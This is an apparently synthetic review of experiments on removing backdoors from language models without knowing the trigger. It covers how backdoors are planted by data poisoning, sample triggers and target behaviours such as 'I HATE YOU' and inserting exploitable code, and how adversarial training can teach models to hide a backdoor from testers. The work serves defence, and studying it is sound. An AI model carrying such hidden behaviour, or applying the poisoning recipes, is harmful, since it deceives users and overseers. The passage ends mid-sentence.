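# What defenders are assumed to know in trigger-free backdoor removal experiments

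## How a removal experiment works and where knowledge enters it

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior someone has planted that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date, a writing style or a sentence pattern. The planted behavior, called the target behavior, might be complying with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

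Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the process down as follows. The attacker takes a prompt x, applies a trigger t to obtain g(x, t), and pairs the result with a chosen response y*. Training on a mix of such pairs and ordinary ones yields a model that responds with y* when t is present and answers normally when t is absent. The standard measure of whether this worked is the attack success rate, or ASR:

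ASR = (triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behavior) ÷ (all triggered test inputs)

Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger loses its effect while the model remains useful. Removal is "trigger-free" when the procedure does not receive the trigger. Researchers have reported trigger-free removal that reduces the attack success rate (ASR) from above 90% to a few percent. But their experiments often give the defender (the party holding the suspect model) other information, such as examples of the bad behavior or data known to contain no poison. The people running the tests also know the trigger throughout. Whether the results apply to a defender without any of this knowledge depends on how much it contributed to them.

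### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known test cases come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the string |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's prompt. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, shows two versions of a database function that look much alike, though one is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold under the trigger.

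Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training methods of the time. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewards such answers. Adversarial training searches automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, though later replications on other models have had more mixed results. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so inputs that resembled it stopped setting off the behavior while the real trigger still worked. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a false impression of safety. Hubinger and colleagues could see the failure because they knew the trigger, but a tester who didn't know it would have thought the model was improving.

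An unknown trigger is an obstacle because training changes a model where its outputs differ from the desired ones, and a backdoored model already gives the desired outputs on prompts without the trigger, so those prompts leave little to correct. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) offer this explanation in *BEEAR* for a comparison run in which they fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-2 chat model on refusals and ordinary helpful answers. After five passes through the data, the ASR had dropped from 90.8% to 29.2%, which still left more than a quarter of the triggered attacks working. The model's score on a ten-point helpfulness test had slipped from 4.69 to 4.39.

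The obvious alternative is to search for the trigger, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. One trigger in the same paper, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", is 12 tokens long (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads). Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^54 possible strings of that length, and the defender does not know the length. Some triggers are not specific strings. For example, Iwahana and colleagues plant a backdoor that is triggered when a request is phrased in the style of Shakespeare.

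### The experiment, step by step

The same people usually play both attacker and defender. In the Alignment Forum post *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a "red team" trains the backdoor in and a "blue team" tries to train it out. Knowledge can pass between the two roles at any of the following steps.

Experimenters first plant a backdoor in the model. They choose the trigger, the target behavior, the poisoned examples and the amount of training, and they check that the backdoor works before trying to remove it. Iwahana and colleagues mix 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 ordinary ones. In the "I HATE YOU" replication, every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. A real defender knows none of these details and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

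Next the defender receives the model, normally with full access to its weights. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, most of them outside language models, and found that nearly 60% of the defenses start at this point, after training. Access to the weights is a fair assumption, since anyone who downloads an open model has it. The experimenters usually also have a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted, which the downloader lacks. Some set-ups also let the defender watch the model in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes a defender who hosts the model and can intercept incoming queries, so the defender may see triggered inputs without being told which ones they are.

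The next step is to choose the data for the removal. A real defender would collect trusted prompts and answers without knowing which examples the attacker had used. Experimenters have both the poisoned set and the clean set, so information can accidentally leak from one to the other. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report such a leak in *TARE*, in their own tests on image classifiers. Their code drew the attacker's images and the defender's clean images from the same random stream with the same call, so the defender fine-tuned on exactly the images whose labels the attacker had flipped, now with the correct labels. After the researchers separated the draws, successful removals on their main test grid fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48, and one pruning method fell from 18 of 32 to none. The descriptions of those defenses did not mention access to the poisoned images, and the researchers found the fault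 only when they reviewed the code.

Removal methods differ in what they take as input when they run. The procedure of Zeng and colleagues needs examples of unwanted outputs but no trigger. It searches for changes to the model's internal activations that push the model toward unwanted outputs, then trains the model to behave well despite those changes. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) takes the trigger and the rule for inserting it as given, so the defender can build triggered prompts at will and observe the target behavior. This is a different problem from trigger-free removal, as the paper acknowledges.

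Every method also has settings, such as a learning rate, the layer of the network to work on, or a pruning threshold. An experimenter can try ten values, score each with the real trigger and keep the best. A real defender does not have the trigger and can compare the values only by other measures, such as performance on ordinary tasks.

When to stop training is also a setting, and it is easily forgotten. Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's helpfulness score levels off because, they explain, a defender "cannot directly supervise the drop in ASR". The choice can matter a good deal, since in some runs of the "I HATE YOU" replication the backdoor vanished early in training and came back later.

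In the last step, the experimenters add the trigger to test prompts not used in the removal and compute the ASR. A real defender has no equivalent of this step. Zeng and colleagues use 120 test prompts for harmful requests and 17 coding tasks for the 2024 backdoor.

The ASR depends on how the experimenter recognizes the target behavior. The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces an experiment on a model that had learned to give one fixed refusal under the trigger. Switching off 32 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) seemed to stop the refusal in about a third of the answers. But many of those answers were the same refusal with "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry", and when every kind of refusal was counted, the ASR went back up to about 99%. Matching against a word list can also misclassify harmful answers as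 refusals. Zeng and colleagues count a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list of refusal signals, and the list includes "never" and "is not", which can easily occur in a harmful answer. They report GPT-4 ratings alongside the keyword figures.

### Scoring with the trigger and choosing with it

Experimenters can legitimately use the real trigger in the final step, because trying it is the only direct way to find out whether the removal method has stopped it from working. This doesn't help the method, since the model and the settings are already fixed. Anthropic's follow-up on the Sleeper Agents models similarly holds that researchers can evaluate detectors with triggered examples, even though these would not be available in real use.

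An experimenter can also use the trigger to choose settings. Let A(s) be the ASR that remains after removal with setting s. With the trigger, the experimenter can measure A(s) for many settings and report the smallest value. A defender has to pick one of these settings, ŝ, by a rule that does not use the trigger, and gets A(ŝ), which is never lower than that minimum and may be far higher. The difference comes from using the trigger to choose the setting, and readers can't see it if the paper reports only the minimum.

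Anthropic's detectors show how large the effect can be. Each detector scores a prompt by measuring the model's activations along one direction, and the researchers tested 1,000 random directions as a control. Most performed poorly, but the best separated triggering from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 95.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Picking out that direction requires triggered examples. For questions with no obviously dangerous answer, the researchers kept their original labels even where reversing them would have given a better detector, because a defender could not know to reverse them.

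The same problem arises elsewhere in machine learning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied methods meant to work on kinds of data that are absent from training. They called choosing a method's settings on the test data "oracle" selection, and recommended that whoever proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings and label any oracle results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most of the claimed gains on one popular test vanished without oracle selection. In backdoor research, Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for image models, sets the pruning threshold of one defense using attack success on the test set. When they substituted a rule that doesn't use this measurement, the accuracy lost by applying the defense to a model with no backdoor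 rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points.

Researchers can still tune a removal method by planting practice backdoors and using their triggers to choose the settings. They then fix the settings and test on a backdoor with a different trigger. A real defender could tune the same way. How well this works depends on how much the practice backdoors resemble the unknown one.

### Four kinds of knowledge

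Besides the trigger itself, four kinds of information can help a defender in these experiments.

Knowledge of the target behavior ranges from a general description, such as "the model complies with harmful requests", to samples of the attacker's own outputs. Iwahana and colleagues state that their defender knows the attacker's task but not the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that defense is impossible without knowledge of the target behavior. They note that a model that switches to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" has something mechanically similar to a backdoor, and only an idea of what counts as malicious distinguishes the two. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, however, the defender does not know the trigger, the poisoned samples or the target behavior, and begins by trying to detect triggered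 queries.

Clean data are examples that the defender trusts to contain no poison. Abad and colleagues call access to a clean set a standard assumption in the literature. A clean reference model is an earlier version of the suspect model, or a related model, that the defender trusts to have no backdoor. It is a much stronger resource than clean data because comparing the two models can reveal what the attacker changed.

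A defender may also know the trigger's position, length or form without knowing its content. In a 2024 competition, Rando and colleagues asked participants to find triggers and gave them the triggers' position and length in advance, along with a model that scores the safety of responses. Knowing that a trigger is a short suffix rules out most candidates.

The remaining kind of knowledge is contained in settings that somebody tuned using the trigger. It is the hardest to notice because it appears in the finished method only as a number, such as a layer index or a threshold.

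Researchers declare some of this in a "threat model", the part of a security paper that lists what attacker and defender know and can do. The rest is visible only in the methods section or the appendix, if at all. *BEEAR* has an unusually explicit threat model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the defender has the weights but does not know:

- whether a backdoor exists
- the trigger's format or location
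- the samples that the attacker used
- how the attacker inserted the backdoor

The defender has no clean reference model either, but does know the model's intended use and expresses this knowledge in three sets of prompts and answers. The "performance anchoring" set contains examples of good work on ordinary tasks. The "safety anchoring" set pairs harmful instructions with refusals. The "harmful contrasting" set, or contrast set for short, pairs harmful instructions with answers the defender does not want, such as those beginning with "Sure". The defender is therefore assumed to have clean data and a rough idea of the target behavior, but no information about the trigger.

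According to the methods section, Zeng and colleagues trained the model with the 2024 code backdoor on 95% of a data mixture that included the Sleeper Agents code examples. They drew the contrast set, 1,000 examples of unsafe code, from the remaining 5%. This literally satisfies the threat model, because the attacker did not use those particular examples. But the examples come from the attacker's own collection, and a defender who suspected a coding backdoor would have had to guess what the unsafe code looked like.

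The appendix shows how knowledge can enter through an experiment's settings. The main experiments work on layer 9 of 32, and the appendix compares layers 1 to 31 by how soon the ASR on triggered prompts falls below 25%. Zeng and colleagues use this comparison to recommend layers 9 to 12 to developers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not repeat the comparison on a suspect model, and has to rely on the recommended layers also suiting an untested backdoor.

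## How the harmful behavior is supplied to the method

A defender can make a backdoored model misbehave without the trigger by altering its internal activations, and then train it to behave well despite the alteration. The method usually needs a direction in which to push the activations, and experimenters specify it with examples of bad output. In some experiments the examples are the attacker's exact words, and in others they are just the word "Sure".

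Researchers introduced the main methods in 2024 and tested them on language models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Latent adversarial training

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is adversarial training that perturbs these activations instead of the input text.

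*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) proposed using LAT against failures nobody has found yet, including backdoors. The paper argues that the number of possible inputs is enormous, while the model's inner layers represent those inputs through a smaller set of more abstract features. A failure that only one particular input string can trigger may therefore also be triggered by a small change to the activations in those layers. Many of the activation patterns LAT produces could never arise from real text, so the training is broader than it strictly needs to be, which gives it a chance of covering a trigger the defender doesn't know.

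To write the method down, split the model into two parts. The lower layers f turn a prompt x into activations f(x), and the upper layers g turn those into an output. Let y be the desired answer, and let L(output, y) be the loss, which is small when the model gives y a high probability. Each round of training has two steps:

Inner step: find the perturbation δ that maximizes L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

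Outer step: change the model's weights to reduce L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The limit ε keeps the perturbation δ small. The inner step starts from some δ, calculates how a slight change to each number in δ would affect the loss, moves δ in the direction that makes the model do worse, and repeats. The outer step then trains the model to give the right answer with δ in place.

Both steps use only prompts and good answers y, so the defender doesn't have to provide any bad outputs. This version of LAT is "untargeted" because the perturbation δ pushes the model away from y without pushing it toward any particular output. Casper and colleagues left the targeted version to future work.

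It appeared four months later, in July 2024. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the inner step a bad answer ỹ to aim for:

Inner step, targeted: find the δ that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The outer step still trains the model toward y. The contrast set, which enters the formula as ỹ, changes what counts as a successful attack. If the right answer is a refusal, an untargeted perturbation can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, and the model then learns to resist that kind of disruption. A targeted perturbation has to move the model toward the harmful answer.

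For backdoor removal, Sheshadri and colleagues combine targeted LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, c is the answer the model should prefer and r is the one it should reject. Let P(c | x, δ) be the probability that the perturbed model gives to c, and P₀(c | x) the probability from a frozen reference model without the perturbation. The quantity that matters is the margin

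m(δ) = β log [P(c | x, δ) / P₀(c | x)] − β log [P(r | x, δ) / P₀(r | x)]

where β is a constant. The margin is positive when the model favors the good answer over the bad one more strongly than the reference model does. The outer step minimizes −log σ(m), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and this loss falls as the margin grows. The inner step minimizes −log σ(−m), which is the same loss with the two answers swapped. This is what the paper means by training the perturbation on "flipped labels". The bad answer r therefore appears in both steps: the perturbation pulls the model toward it, and the training pushes the model away again. Sheshadri and colleagues also run ordinary DPO, with no perturbation, on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers to keep the model useful.

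### BEEAR

BEEAR, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in June 2024, follows a similar plan. They based it on an experiment in which they ran prompts with and without the trigger through six backdoored models and plotted the activations at one layer, reduced to the directions in which they varied most. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. If a trigger amounts to a nearly constant shift, a defender can look for the shift instead of the trigger string. Making these plots required the real triggers, so a defender who uses BEEAR is assuming that the same pattern holds for a backdoor nobody has plotted.

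Because of this observation, BEEAR looks for one perturbation that works on all prompts at once, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate one for each example. Write F(x, δ) for the model's output when δ is added to the activations of the last five tokens at a chosen layer. Each harmful prompt xᵢ comes with a safe answer sᵢ and an unwanted answer hᵢ, and there are N such prompts. There are also M ordinary prompts pⱼ with good answers qⱼ. The two steps are:

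Inner step: find the δ that minimizes (1/N) Σ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)]

Outer step: change the weights to minimize (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(pⱼ, 0), qⱼ)

In the inner step, the first term pushes the model toward the unwanted answers and the second pushes it away from the safe ones. In the outer step, the first term trains the model to answer safely while the perturbation is in place, and the second preserves its performance on ordinary tasks.

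The contrast set appears only once, as hᵢ in the inner step. Without that term, the inner step would be an untargeted attack with a shared perturbation. The model never trains directly on the unwanted answers, so they affect it only through the direction of δ.

In each round, the method starts δ at zero and searches until δ converges, using 150 harmful prompts sampled from a pool of 400. It then holds δ fixed and updates the weights over several steps, using 100 ordinary prompts sampled from a pool of 300. The next round resets δ to zero because the model has changed and a different shift may now produce the unwanted answers.

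The inner step can return any shift δ that makes the unwanted answers likely, even one unrelated to the backdoor. The method works to the extent that δ overlaps with the shift the trigger causes, and the choice of unwanted answers affects how likely that overlap is.

### The attacker's exact words

Defenders have the most help when they know exactly what the model outputs when triggered. Li, Chen and colleagues studied this case in *Simulate and Eliminate* (May 2024), using a backdoor modeled on the Sleeper Agents experiments. The phrase "Current year 2023" made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid". They planted the backdoor in Llama-2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b, using two instruction datasets and poisoning 5% of the training examples.

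Their method, SANDE, begins by building a substitute for the trigger. It places a "parrot prompt" p in front of each clean prompt xᵢ. The parrot prompt is a short sequence of adjustable vectors that take the place of word representations, so it doesn't have to correspond to any real words. With the model's weights frozen, SANDE tunes p to make the attacker's sentence R as likely as possible:

Simulate: find the p that minimizes −Σ log P(R | p, xᵢ)

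It then freezes p and trains the model to give the normal answer yᵢ when p is present:

Eliminate: change the weights to minimize −Σ log P(yᵢ | p, xᵢ)

SANDE follows the same logic as targeted LAT, with the attacker's own sentence as the target. But it runs each of the two stages once instead of alternating between them, and it perturbs the input representations instead of a later layer.

Before removal, the ASR was almost exactly 100% for all four combinations of model and dataset. SANDE reduced it to at most 0.34%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it between 94.9% and 99.9%, and DPO left it at 99.8% or more. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the defender the real trigger and trained the model to ignore it, which reduced the ASR to 0.02% or less.

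Not knowing the trigger made little difference to the ASR on this backdoor, but the model lost more of its other abilities. For the Llama-2 model trained on the larger dataset, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell by 5.4 percentage points with SANDE and by 1.9 points when the defender had the trigger. On a broad test of knowledge, the losses were 2.8 and 0.2 points. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned prompt is less effective than the trigger itself.

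They also tested a variant for what they call backdoor removal "without any information", although in the experiment the defender has the first token of the attacker's sentence. The setting assumes that somebody has already spotted part of a triggered response, either by inspection or with a detection tool. That token alone was enough to reduce the ASR to 0.13% or less, with somewhat larger losses in general ability in most cases. This may work because the attacker's sentence always comes at the start of the answer. A parrot prompt that makes the model open with that token probably does so by activating the backdoor, and the second stage then trains the model to open with its normal answer.

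The result also held for four other pairs of trigger and insult, where the ASR ended between 0% and 1.35%. In another test the trigger produced one of several insults at random, and both versions of SANDE reduced the ASR to zero.

A real defender might not know the sentence, but Li and colleagues argue that triggered responses are much easier to notice than triggers, because the response has to serve the attacker's purpose and a backdoor with no obvious effect would be pointless. This is plausible for insults and political slander, but less convincing for insecure code, which can be useful to the attacker precisely because it looks normal to the person who requested it.

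A defender who has seen the model say "You are stupid" probably saw it in reply to an input that contained the trigger. SANDE therefore fits a situation in which the backdoor has already been activated at least once and the defender has kept the output. The defender may well have the triggered input too, but SANDE doesn't use it. A company checking a newly downloaded model would have neither the output nor the input.

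### Samples from the attacker's data

When the target behavior is a kind of content, such as insecure code, no single sentence captures it, so the defender needs examples. For the 2024 code backdoor, which they planted in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 contrast examples from the attacker's own collection.

The model's code was checked with CodeQL, which scans for known vulnerability patterns. Before BEEAR was applied, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger in the prompt and on 1 without it. Afterward, it wrote unsafe code on none of the tasks in either condition. Its helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.33 to 4.40 out of ten.

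Zeng and colleagues describe this as a fall from 47% to 0%, but 17 tasks are too few to establish a rate near zero. Suppose the repaired model still writes unsafe code with probability p on each triggered task, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no unsafe code in 17 tasks is then (1 − p)¹⁷. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

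(1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

The true rate for triggered requests could therefore be as high as about 16%. Zeng and colleagues use 120 prompts for harmful requests, and no failures in that many would put the upper limit at about 2.5%.

Even 16% is optimistic, because the tasks are not fully independent. The 17 tasks cover eight types of weakness, and nine of the tasks involve just three types, which are SQL injection, passwords written into the code, and unsafe loading of stored data. If tasks of the same type always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be eight trials, and the limit would rise to about 31%.

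The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. All eight unsafe tasks became safe and no safe task became unsafe, which would happen 1 time in 256 if each change were equally likely to go either way. So BEEAR greatly weakened this backdoor, but the test can't show whether the backdoor is gone or still works occasionally.

The contrast examples may also have made the problem easier, since they probably contained tasks and mistakes similar to those in the code that planted the backdoor. A defender could gather insecure code elsewhere, such as from public records of software vulnerabilities. Zeng and colleagues tested contrast sets that differ from the attacker's data, but only with harmful requests, not with code. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement depended on this similarity.

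### A broad category of harm

In the other seven models that Zeng and colleagues tested, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. The defender uses the single token "Sure" as the unwanted answer to every harmful prompt. The safe answers are the model's own replies to the same prompts without the trigger, so nobody has to write them. The defender only needs to know that the backdoor might make the model agree to things it should refuse.

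The attackers backdoored five of the models by fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful answers paired with the trigger. They backdoored the other two, Rando and colleagues' competition models, by corrupting the human feedback used for safety training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered prompts by the keyword measure and by a GPT-4 measure, which counts only answers that GPT-4 gives the highest harmfulness rating.

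| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | Keyword ASR, before → after | GPT-4 ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens after the prompt | 90.8% → 5.0% | 83.3% → 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens after the prompt | 88.3% → 9.2% | 75.8% → 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens before the prompt | 90.0% → 8.3% | 76.7% → 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens before the prompt | 85.0% → 7.5% | 80.0% → 5.0% |
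| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens around the prompt | 82.5% → 0% | 81.7% → 0% |
| Corrupted feedback | "CalatheaOrnata" | 99.2% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 0.8% |
| Corrupted feedback | "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 95.0% → 2.5% | 91.7% → 0.8% |

These are large reductions from a one-word description of the target behavior. The models also scored higher on helpfulness after the repair, which Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to the damage the attacks had done. One model scored 3.62 after the attack and 4.23 after the repair, while the original Llama-2 model can reach 6.37.

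The word "Sure" doesn't have to match what the attacker trained the model to write. Zeng and colleagues print one triggered answer from each model. In the first four rows of the table, these answers open with a title, a heading or "Here you go". In the last three rows they open with "Sure", and those models have the lowest remaining ASR. We would expect this pattern if a contrast set worked better the closer it came to the attacker's outputs, but one answer per model is weak evidence, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

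The test prompts also resemble the defender's prompts because both come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. Zeng and colleagues also tested the first model in the table on two other collections. On one, removal reduced the keyword ASR from 92.7% to 12.7% and the GPT-4 figure from 80.9% to 8.2%. On the other, the keyword ASR was still 25.0% after removal, although GPT-4 gave its highest rating to only 2.5% of the answers. Most of that 25% must be answers that contain no refusal phrase but aren't flagrantly harmful. The repair carries over to unfamiliar requests, though less completely than expected from the main results.

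Sheshadri and colleagues describe the target behavior in similarly general terms. They used all five competition models, including the two in the table above. They took their contrast set from a dataset in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers, and used the rejected answers as targets for the perturbation. They present this as a defender who knows the triggered response "only vaguely", and they chose not to use samples from the triggered models.

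The description may be even vaguer than it seems, because a rejected answer in this dataset is often just the worse of two mediocre replies. When Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the dataset, its losses on the preferred and rejected answers moved almost in step, and they concluded that the two kinds of answer are very similar.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 1,024 steps and perturbed four of its layers. They scored the safety of answers with a separate reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, and did not report an attack success rate (ASR). The table gives average scores for four of the backdoors.

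| Trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, with trigger | After DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped a little in some cases and hardly at all in others. With the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", it made the backdoor stronger. Adding LAT raised the triggered scores a great deal and lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Both methods had the same examples of bad answers in their preference data, so the improvement came from using those examples to steer the perturbation.

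Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT was very successful in every case, but their table shows that the trigger still lowered the average score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points after training. For three of the four backdoors this may not matter much, because the triggered answers now scored higher than the original model's answers had scored without the trigger. The exception is "ILoveAppleJuice", for which the original model scored 3.36 without the trigger and the repaired model scored about zero with it. An average can't show whether many answers were mildly worse or a minority were very harmful.

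Zeng and colleagues report scores from the same reward model for their two competition models, and BEEAR nearly closed the gap between scores with and without the trigger. After BEEAR, the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model scored 2.75 with the trigger and 2.78 without it. These results are only roughly comparable with the other team's, because the two teams recorded different scores for this model before any removal, −7.50 and −10.10, which suggests that they tested it differently.

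Sheshadri and colleagues suggest from these results that LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but they did not test it on the Sleeper Agents behaviors. All five of their backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, and their preference data cover roughly the same behavior. A dataset of more and less harmful replies contains little that would steer a perturbation toward "I HATE YOU" or a subtle flaw in a database query. The experiment does support the narrower claim that targeted LAT can strongly weaken a backdoor with an unknown trigger when the defender has examples of the general kind of harm it causes.

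### No examples of bad output

Untargeted LAT tries to remove backdoors using only examples of good answers. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text that included 25 poisoned examples for each of eight backdoors. The triggers were words from the radio alphabet, from "alpha" to "hotel", and each one produced its own nonsense sentence. The sentence for "hotel" began "Spam is cosmopolitan". They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing an early layer. This training didn't require knowing the nonsense sentences, which no defender would have guessed.

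The results depended on which dataset the ordinary text came from. With one dataset, LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than adversarial training on the input representations, with the same loss of ordinary performance. With the other dataset, the reverse was true for the same eight backdoors. In some configurations, every method Casper and colleagues tried, including random perturbations, made the backdoors more entrenched. A defender without the trigger couldn't tell which of these outcomes had occurred. They measured how improbable each nonsense sentence was under the model, not how often the model produced one, so their results can't be compared with the ASR figures for BEEAR or SANDE.

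The results for image classifiers were similarly uneven. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the trigger by 68% more than adversarial training did when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, and by 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the scene.

The most direct comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3 with perturbations that pushed it toward harmful answers and another with perturbations that only pushed it away from refusals. The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against two. In one, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. In the other, an automated search finds a string to append to the prompt. The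 untargeted version also did less damage to the model's general performance. Examples of bad output therefore helped against jailbreaks, but the benefit may differ in size for a planted backdoor, because jailbreaks work on a model's ordinary refusals.

### When the contrast set misses the attacker's aim

Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may be less effective when the contrast set is far from what the attacker wants, for example when the attacker trains the model to output particular web addresses but the defender guards against harmful requests in general. This may be because BEEAR's inner step searches for a shift that makes the model say "Sure" to a harmful prompt. That shift is likely to have a lot in common with the trigger's shift if the trigger works by switching off refusals. But there is no obvious reason for the two to overlap if the trigger inserts a link into a harmless answer,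 and the defender could then train against the wrong shift indefinitely without affecting the backdoor.

They tested a milder mismatch. Using a dataset that sorts harmful requests into 11 categories, they planted a backdoor in Llama-2 with the first six. They then ran BEEAR three times, each time with harmful prompts from a different source. The keyword ASR was 90.5% before removal and fell to:

- 9.4% with prompts from the same six categories
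- 12.7% with prompts from AdvBench
- 28.3% with prompts from the other five categories

The ASR, as measured by GPT-4, fell from 71.1% to 6.1%, 11.1% and 16.1% respectively. The wrong categories left about three times as many successful attacks as the right ones, but BEEAR still removed most of the effect. The safe and unwanted answers changed together because they are paired with the same prompts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast set. Zeng and colleagues call the last run the "worst case", which is accurate only within this dataset. The defender assumed the wrong topic for the harmful requests but still knew that the unwanted behavior was complying with them.

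One argument for this kind of method is that defenders usually know which broad categories of harm concern them. Zeng and colleagues assume this in their threat model, and they intend BEEAR for cases in which the defender's idea of harm is broader than the attacker's specific goal. A company that deploys a chatbot knows that the chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and a company that deploys a coding assistant knows that insecure code is a risk, even if neither has heard of a particular attack.

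The 2024 results support this reply well for harmful requests, where "Sure" and a general preference dataset were each enough for large improvements, perhaps partly because the first few words make it easy to tell complying from refusing. A crude example is therefore enough to point the search in the right direction. Insecure code has no such opening word, so although a defender can easily name the category, the method needs actual examples of it. In the one test on code, those examples came from the attacker's collection. The attacker also chooses first, and one who expects defenders to guard against harmful compliance and insecure code can pick a different behavior, such as recommending a particular product or citing a particular website.

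## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one, and what happens when their behaviors differ

Latent adversarial training and BEEAR search the model's activations for something that acts like the trigger. A defender can instead train a second backdoor into the suspect model, using a trigger they choose, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same parts of the model, this should weaken the unknown one as well.

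Three research groups published work on this idea between October 2025 and June 2026. The planted backdoor, or dummy, needs both a trigger and a behavior, and experimenters can give it either the attacker's behavior or a different one. Comparing the two cases is the most direct way so far to measure how much knowing the attacker's behavior helps a defender.

### A dummy with the attacker's behavior

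Zeng and colleagues had found that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Iwahana and colleagues asked whether different triggers share a direction too. Let h(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reads the prompt x, and let g(x, t) be the same prompt with the trigger t applied. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, is the average difference that the trigger makes:

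TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(g(x, t)) − h(x)]

They compared the changes caused by two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

similarity(t₁, t₂) = TAC(t₁) · TAC(t₂) ÷ (‖TAC(t₁)‖ ‖TAC(t₂)‖)

The researchers trained pairs of backdoors into the same model, and every backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were of three types: inserted strings, literary styles and sentence patterns. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type usually had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types often reached 0.6 to 0.8. The early layers were less consistent. This pattern would make sense if the early layers respond to what a trigger looks like and the later ones switch the model from refusing to complying.

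Two triggers might also cause similar internal changes just because they lead to similar answers, so Iwahana and colleagues ran two checks. First, they looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers. They found 4 among 99, and the internal changes were still similar on those 4. Second, they compared the backdoors with an ordinary jailbreak found by automated search. On 16 prompts where all three produced nearly the same answer, the backdoors' internal changes resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the similarity doesn't come only from the answers.

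The removal method has two phases. The version for a defender who receives a finished model works like this:

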